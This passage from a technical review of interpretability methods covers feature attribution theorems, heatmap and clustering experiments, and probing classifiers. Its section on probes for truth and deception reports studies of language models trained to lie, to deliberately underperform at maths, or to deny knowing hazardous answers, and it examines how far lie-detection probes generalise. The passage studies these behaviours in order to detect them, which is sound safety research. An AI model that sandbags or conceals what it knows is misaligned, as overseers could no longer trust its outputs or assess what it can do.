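The gradient distinguishes the two models, with a slope of 1 for f and −1 for g, but it has the opposite weakness of not measuring the effect of larger changes. At x = 0.75, g peaks and its slope is zero, yet setting the feature to 0 would lower the output from 1.125 to 0. A tester therefore has to decide which change matters before choosing a score.

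### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem extends far beyond this example. Their theorems cover any attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

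Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The impossibility theorems for such methods also require that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are normally rich enough.

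Under these conditions, the class contains a model for every combination of score and behaviour near the input. With one feature, for example, a model could equal x above 0.8 but rise in a straight line to 5 as x falls from 0.8 to 0. Near x = 1 it is identical to f, yet its score is 1 − 5 = −4 instead of 1. Changing the model far from the input can therefore produce any score without affecting how the model responds to small changes in the input.

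Now suppose an auditor uses only the scores to decide whether a network responds to a feature. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of flagging any network that does respond, and specificity the lowest chance of clearing any network that does not. The main theorem implies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gets 50% on each, so no rule based on these scores has a better guarantee than guessing. But for small enough changes, a rule based on the plain gradient can reach 100% on both.

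Like the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues about feature visualization, this result describes the worst case. Trained networks might not have the same problems as the constructed ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average over a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the score had the opposite sign to the slope at the input in 25–50% of these models.

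They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attribution scores predicted how the output would respond. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method did about as well as guessing on images.

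The image result tested only single pixels as features, so it doesn't show that attribution methods fail on larger regions. A method could fail to predict the effect of one pixel and still correctly highlight a whole patch of grass.

A second theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns correlated features. If two such features play symmetrical roles in the data, any model that relies more on one has an equally accurate counterpart that relies more on the other. A ranking of the features therefore cannot be both faithful to each model and the same across models. This matters less to a tester than to someone using attributions to learn about the data, because the tester wants to know what one particular network does and should expect a retrained network to differ.

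Two attribution methods may agree because they share assumptions, so their agreement doesn't establish that their scores are correct. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods obeying the usual axioms tend to give similar scores.

### What direct queries cost

The theorems limit conclusions based on attribution scores alone. This limit does not apply when someone can run the network on new inputs and observe its behaviour directly.

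Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the tester wants to detect a change of at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ. Because the output cannot jump, a change that appears at one value must also be partly visible at nearby values. Testing n random values never produces a false alarm, and it detects the change with probability

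1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change, so five queries detect it 92% of the time. When ten pixels can vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. This is about what one would expect if every pixel had to fall in the right 40% of its range at once, since 0.4¹⁰ is about one in 9,500. By the same reasoning, 20 pixels would take about 200 million queries.

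Testing pixels by brute force is therefore infeasible for a photograph. A generator requires fewer tests because it changes thousands of pixels together, so that "grass or sand" becomes one feature with two values. However, the edit may also change something else, as described in the previous section.

The two approaches can also measure the same effect. If the baseline for integrated gradients is a copy of the photograph with sand in place of grass, then by completeness the scores of the changed pixels add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. The counterfactual test measures the same difference, and integrated gradients only adds a division of it among the pixels.

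### Can a heatmap reveal an unsuspected cue?

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class. They also trained networks that did not rely on these cues.

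For images containing the tag, each heatmap was compared with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. In the table, "high" means a similarity above 0.75 and "moderate" means one between 0.5 and 0.7. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals as it works backwards through the network.

| Method | Bone age, reliant / normal network | Knee, reliant / normal | Dog breeds, reliant / normal |
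|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much in networks that ignored it as in networks that relied on it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. All four methods also had trouble showing when a network relied on the blurred background.

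A user who doesn't suspect that a network relies on a hospital tag may look only at images without the tag, where a heatmap cannot highlight it. On such images, the bone-age heatmaps of reliant and normal networks were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. But a user with a single network could not make this comparison, and the differences would not suggest a hospital tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

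| Explanation shown | Not warned, normal / reliant network | Warned, normal / reliant network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV, which tests named concepts | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

People who saw heatmaps rated the reliant network lower than the normal one, but their median rating for it was neutral rather than negative. Warning them did not change the median rating for either network. Only people who were warned and used TCAV tended to reject the reliant network, and TCAV requires someone to name the suspected concept in advance.

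Adebayo and colleagues still consider attribution useful for checking a visible cue that someone already suspects. The user would choose images that contain the cue and compute attribution scores for the class the cue is thought to favour. Given the false alarms in the first table, removing the cue from those images and running the network again would be a better final check.

### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

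*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* gave attribution methods an easier task than discovering a planted trigger. Each method received images that already contained a trigger and only had to highlight it. The researchers tested 16 methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, using 100 images with patch triggers. They measured how well each heatmap correlated with the true location of the patch, and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and has no information about the network.

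Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods (gradient saliency, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling) did modestly better than the detector on average, but integrated gradients did not.

All six methods except gradient saliency change the input and run the network again. Occlusion is effectively a crude generated test that covers part of the input with a plain square instead of editing it realistically. The ranking therefore gives some support to testing by intervention, even among attribution methods. But occlusion is known to struggle with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features.

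The measure may also be too strict. It treats the whole patch as the right answer, but a network that recognises a smiley emoji by its eyes should produce a heatmap that highlights only the eyes. The experiment does not directly compare the attribution methods with the synthesis methods, because people judged the synthesis methods by choosing among eight options. The clearest difference is that the attribution methods needed images containing the trigger, while the synthesis methods helped people identify some triggers without any such images.

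### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

A single heatmap may look reasonable even if the network relies on a shortcut, because not every image contains the cue. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their study of the horse photographs, groups similar heatmaps from many images. If most horse images have high scores on the animal but a fifth have them in one corner, that fifth should form its own cluster.

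SpRAy usually starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance R_j among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. SpRAy then measures how similar each pair of heatmaps is, links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, and finds clusters in the resulting graph. A person inspects the clusters and decides whether any represent a shortcut.

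Chen and colleagues compared SpRAy with DETECT on the eyeglasses task. A standard rule gave nine clusters of heatmaps, but the heatmaps formed a mostly continuous spread when plotted. Many clusters highlighted the area around the glasses, which could mean that the network used the glasses themselves, the style of the frames or the eyebrows behind them. DETECT, by contrast, could change the eyebrows and leave the glasses in place.

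The comparison illustrates a limit of heatmaps, which show where a cue is but not which property of that area matters. It is weak evidence about which of the two tools is better. Chen and colleagues found no official code for SpRAy, so they had to write their own version, and they could not score either tool because nobody knew the correct list of shortcuts.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on images whose misleading cues were already known, using it to sort the small datasets from their comparison of correction methods by cue. These datasets usually had only ten images in each of the rarest combinations of class and cue. For each SpRAy group, the table shows the share of images whose cue SpRAy identified correctly, from the worst group to the best.

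| Task and misleading cue | Accuracy, worst to best group |
|---|---|
| Square, background brightness | 82–100% |
| Smiling, opacity of a watermark | 20–99% |
| Tumours, cue imbalanced in one class only | 65–100% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 63–97% |
| Blond hair, sex | no usable groups |

SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only six of them belonged there. This is surprising because SpRAy became well known for detecting a corner tag. However, every face in this experiment had a watermark and only its opacity varied, so the faces were harder to tell apart by their heatmaps.

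Even these results depended on Delzer and Bender drawing the clusters by hand after trying many settings, because automatic clustering almost never worked. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found the same groups.

Some of SpRAy's failures may have revealed other shortcuts that the networks had learned. In the tumour images, SpRAy sometimes grouped pictures by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and in the blond-hair task it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted the bar and the background as distractions from the cue they had planted. Removing the bar or changing the background would show whether the networks' output depends on them.

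Errors in SpRAy's groups also affected attempts to correct the networks. One correction method needs labels showing which images contain the cue. On the follicle images, it reached an average accuracy of 79.8% with the true labels and 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. CFKD, which doesn't need these labels, reached 83.9%.

### The case for attribution

Attribution has some clear advantages over generating test inputs. A gradient heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a tester can compute heatmaps for an entire dataset. The tester can also use real photographs, which avoids the risk that a generator has changed the object the network is supposed to recognize. Attribution has exposed real shortcuts, including a classifier's reliance on a copyright tag to recognize pictures of horses.

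*Feature salience* (2026) questions what that last example proves. It argues that attribution scores depend on how salient a feature is, not on how much it reveals about the correct answer. Seeing the tag in a heatmap and then finding that it occurs mainly in one class would therefore not show that attribution can systematically detect shortcuts. This is a fair objection to treating the heatmap as proof. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also used the heatmap to choose what to edit, and they showed that the classifier relied on the tag by cutting it out and by pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari.

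Several recent methods try to make heatmaps more informative by combining many of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into labelled segments, such as sky or grass, and records each segment's average attribution score in a table. In its tests, the table revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images. Such a table gives the tester the names of segments as well as their locations, but it would not list a cue that has no segment of its own, such as blur.

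*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of three models across a whole dataset. The tests check whether an apparent pattern is stronger than expected by chance, which looking at individual heatmaps does not.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) extends attribution to the training data by linking a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. The paper reports that this reveals patch shortcuts that ordinary attribution misses. The method could also help explain where a shortcut came from, which a generated test cannot do.

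*Hide and Seek* (2026) provides the most direct recent test of whether concept scores reflect how much a network relies on each concept. It trains networks with a planted shortcut at four rates and measures the average size of the scores for real concepts, 26 in a face dataset and 103 in a dataset of everyday scenes. As a network relies more on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images and its scores for real concepts should both fall. For the paper's own method, the correlation between accuracy and average score size was 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes. None of the three versions of a competing method gave consistent results on both datasets.

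This is good evidence that some attribution scores can track a network's overall reliance on legitimate features. It doesn't show that they can identify an unknown shortcut, because the measure averages over a fixed list of real concepts. A tester could infer from a fall in the average that something was wrong, but not what had replaced those concepts.

Attribution is more dependable when a direct test follows it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution to map the regions that contribute to a shortcut, then intervenes on them inside the network to see whether the network's performance changes. XMutant also uses attribution scores to guide its edits, and DETECT uses gradients to decide which generator controls to try.

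When a heatmap guides the choice of edits, a false alarm only wastes a test, because an edit that leaves the output unchanged gives no evidence of reliance. A missed cue is more serious. If the heatmap misses a blurred background, as often happened in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, a generator that edits only the highlighted regions will never test it. Making some edits at random, regardless of the scores, could reveal such cues and would help estimate how many the attribution method misses.

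## Comparison with probing classifiers

In probing, researchers record a network's activations and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the input from them. Unlike attribution, this method does not consider the network's output. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, whether or not the network relies on it.

### Training and scoring a probe

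To build a probe for grass, a researcher collects photographs labelled "grass" or "no grass", runs them through the network, and records the activations h at one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed. The usual probe is linear:

p(grass) = σ(w·h + c)

Here w holds one weight per activation, c is a constant, and σ turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts only w and c. A simpler version sets w to the mean activations for photographs with grass minus the mean activations for photographs without it. The researcher then measures accuracy or AUC on photographs not used to fit the probe.

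Suppose a is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The network's last hidden layer has two units with activations 5a and b, and its logit for "cow" is the first activation. If both animals appear equally often on both backgrounds, the mean of the first activation is the same with grass as with sand. The difference between the mean activations for grass and sand is then (0, 2), and the probe's score is 2b, so the probe identifies the background every time. Yet replacing the grass behind a cow with sand leaves the logit at 5, so the network does not rely on the background even though its hidden layer encodes it.

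Now suppose the animal and the background agree in 90% of the probe's training photographs. The average of a is then 0.8 with grass and −0.8 with sand, so the difference of means becomes (8, 2). The probe's score is 8·5a + 2·b = 40a + 2b, which always has the same sign as a. The "grass" probe has become a cow detector:

| Share of test photographs where animal and background agree | Probe trained on independent features | Probe trained on correlated features |
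|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

A probe, like the network, can therefore learn a shortcut, and testing it on similar photographs won't expose the problem. Fitting w by logistic regression would solve the problem in this small example, because only b separates the two groups perfectly. But a real network has thousands of noisy activations, and many choices of w may fit the training examples about equally well.

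### What a high score means

A probe can also score well by memorising answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model released in 2018. For a control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary. Because these tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

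| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained almost nothing on the real task and could memorise nearly any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to identify.

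*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that random tags still depend on the word's identity, which the activations encode, so high accuracy on the control task is not due to the probe alone. The paper's own probing method scored 74% on random tags, although its other tests suggested it was the most selective method.

Researchers still use control tasks, but they can now design them to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's performance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real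 probes at the layers it focuses on beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another.

A probe can have high selectivity while detecting a correlated feature instead of the intended property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. In the cow-and-camel example, the two-unit grass probe would score about 50% with random labels on a large set of photographs, so its selectivity would be about 40 points even though it detects cows rather than grass. Control tasks can rule out memorisation, but ruling out a correlated feature requires data in which the two features vary separately.

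Even when a probe detects the right property, the network may not have needed it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe of a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

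Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, they inserted the letter "c" at random into artificial strings, although it had no bearing on the task. Probes still detected it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

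These experiments show that tense was no help in the training task, but they don't show that the networks' answers were unaffected by it. To check this, a researcher could rewrite both sentences in the present tense and see whether the answer changes.

### Removing a property from the activations

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested how removing the information a probe finds affects BERT's word predictions. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and edited BERT's activations to delete the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

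BERT's accuracy before any deletion was 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
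| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries quite well, but deleting that information did not harm word prediction. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict the effect of deletion, although six is few for such a comparison.

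The result for grammatical relations is less convincing. BERT's representation has only 768 dimensions, so deleting any 738 of them leaves very little. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but deleting 738 random dimensions causes most of the same drop in accuracy.

The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, which explains the 94% accuracy. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7%. Deleting information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Phrase boundaries may therefore help slightly with guessing a hidden word, even though they don't help with reproducing a visible one.

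Errors in the probe also carry over to deletion. In the cow-and-camel network, deleting the faulty grass probe's direction (8, 2) lowers the logit for a cow on grass from 5 to 0.06, so the network appears to depend heavily on the background, although it doesn't use the background at all. Swapping the grass for sand in the photograph would reveal the error.

Elazar and colleagues checked for this kind of error by restoring the deleted property to BERT as an explicit label and retraining the final layer. Accuracy returned to about 93% or higher for every property except grammatical relation, where it reached only 74%. This suggests that the deletion had removed other information along with grammatical relations. Even a successful check is not conclusive, because a label that correlates closely with the information the network uses could also restore most of the accuracy.

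### Probes for truth and deception

Much recent work on probes tries to detect when a language model states something it believes to be false. *Still no lie detector for language models* found that two early methods for reading a model's beliefs failed to generalise in very basic ways. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for example, a probe trained on simple statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but on versions containing "not", its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked false statements above true ones. The probe may have been detecting whether the subject and the rest of the statement belong together, which they do in a statement containing "not" when that statement is false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

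In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind and did well on the other four. But the AUC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets worked on all of them, so a general direction exists. But finding it required examples of every kind of lie, and someone looking for an unfamiliar kind would not have those examples.

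Lies a model learned in training are harder to detect than lies it was prompted to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as deliberately underperforming at maths, and tested two kinds of probe. One came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The other, their own design, reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest.

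| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted / trained lies | AUC, prompted / trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling something a lie, and it fell less than balanced accuracy did. The probes therefore kept some information about the trained lies, but the thresholds were a poor fit for those lies. An error in threshold code had also affected the original Apollo work, which reported that its probe caught 96% or more of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After correcting the error, Cooney and colleagues found that the probe caught 73.2% at that rate.

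Training may not explain the Apollo probe's failure, because the probe also did poorly when an ordinary model was prompted to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that case, so training is the more likely cause of its decline.

Any such test also has to establish what the model believes. A model that has learned to call the sky green may believe it, and then there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning, and used held-out questions to check whether some of the beliefs carried over to new situations.

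A probe trained to detect lying can also end up detecting the words models usually use when they lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) studies models that deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a rule that ignores the activations and checks only whether the reply is a denial has an AUC of 0.916. The paper then compares 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all consisting of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." In this comparison, directions derived from honest and deceptive role-play did no better on Llama than random directions could.

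They built another direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denials after every question. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Its success may not be entirely due to what the model knows, because a text classifier told the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time.

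More varied training data helps in some cases. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on many writing styles and reports an average AUC of 0.979–0.983 on unseen styles. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that combining datasets did not help with new kinds of lie. Their detectors, which were fine-tuned language models rather than activation probes, reached an AUC of 0.95 on familiar kinds and 0.70–0.75 on new ones. The two results are compatible, since a familiar task in a new style is probably closer to the training data than a new kind of lie.

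The drop can be even larger. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a forum post about five small models, reports an average AUC of 0.88–0.91 on the dataset used for training and 0.468 on other datasets. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend choosing a probe to match the kind of deception an organisation expects. That is sensible for a known threat, but, as with a hand-written test, someone has to suspect the problem in advance.

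### Knowledge that does not appear in the answers

Generated tests can miss knowledge that a probe would find, because they detect only what changes the output on the inputs tried. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that language models hold but do not express. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and defined knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

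The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than every score based on outputs, they call the difference hidden knowledge. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B produced these scores:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
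|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, although the model would output "BMW" about three times in four. A probe that simply favoured words from the question would do equally well here. That explanation is much less plausible for most of the other questions, which asked about people's spouses, books' authors and musicians' record labels.

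Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers to other questions, while the output-based scores involved no such training.

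A better prompt can elicit some apparently hidden knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and asked them to supply the fact. They counted a fact as encoded if a model usually succeeded on at least one of two such tasks, and as known if it usually answered all four ordinary questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

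The definitions create part of this gap. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would pass at least one of two for 99% of facts and all four for only 66%. But the failures were systematic. Models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the text presented the fact, yet in multiple choice they recognised the answer equally well in either order. This suggests that they had stored the fact but had trouble retrieving it.

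*From Storage to Access* (2026) treats a model's most likely answer as a lower limit on what the model has stored. To test for facts that a model has stored but doesn't give as its most likely answer, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token of the correct answer and lets the model finish. As a control, it also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type, since a hint could make a guess look like recall.

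Prompting can sometimes also elicit knowledge that a model deliberately withholds. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking a censored model to classify its own answer detected its lies well, and that probes were an alternative that required fewer resources. Hopkins and colleagues got an AUC of 0.98–0.99 by asking a large Qwen model about its own lies, but small models did about as well as guessing.

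### Three senses of "the network knows X"

These experiments measure different things, and "knows" could describe any of them:

| Sense | What supports it | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| X is decodable | A probe that still works when correlated features vary separately | Another layer or a more complex probe might reveal X |
| X affects the output | A counterfactual pair, or an edit to the activations, that changes the output | X might matter on other inputs, or another cue might be compensating |
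| X can be elicited | A prompt that makes the model state X, with a control for guessing | A different prompt might work |

A probe can decode information that doesn't affect the output, such as the background in the cow-and-camel network. The right answer to the Volvo question was also decodable, but 1,000 attempts never elicited the full company name. Activity alone establishes even less. Bender and colleagues found that the most active direction in their railway photographs was uninformative about the classifier's decision. Reading activations has helped auditors only modestly, partly because they still had to work out the right hypothesis from what they read.

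Editing activations helps connect the first sense to the second. Besides deleting a direction, a researcher can add it and observe the output, which is called steering. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured the change in the odds of the correct answer relative to an incorrect one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised these odds by about 5% on average. The general direction, which decoded truth everywhere, lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, but the results show that the best direction for reading a property need not be a good one for changing behaviour.

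A direction that fails as a classifier can still change a model's behavior. In a small steering test, Al Zami and colleagues used a role-play direction to reduce how often a model disclosed a hidden fact, even though that direction could not separate lies from identically worded honest denials on Llama.

Steering may also produce activations that no real input would, so it doesn't replace testing on inputs. If steering along a "grass" direction changes a classifier's answer, replacing the grass in a photograph would show whether the background has that effect. Probes can help build such tests. For example, Graham and colleagues used a probe's direction, rather than the model's wrong answers, as the target of a prompt search.
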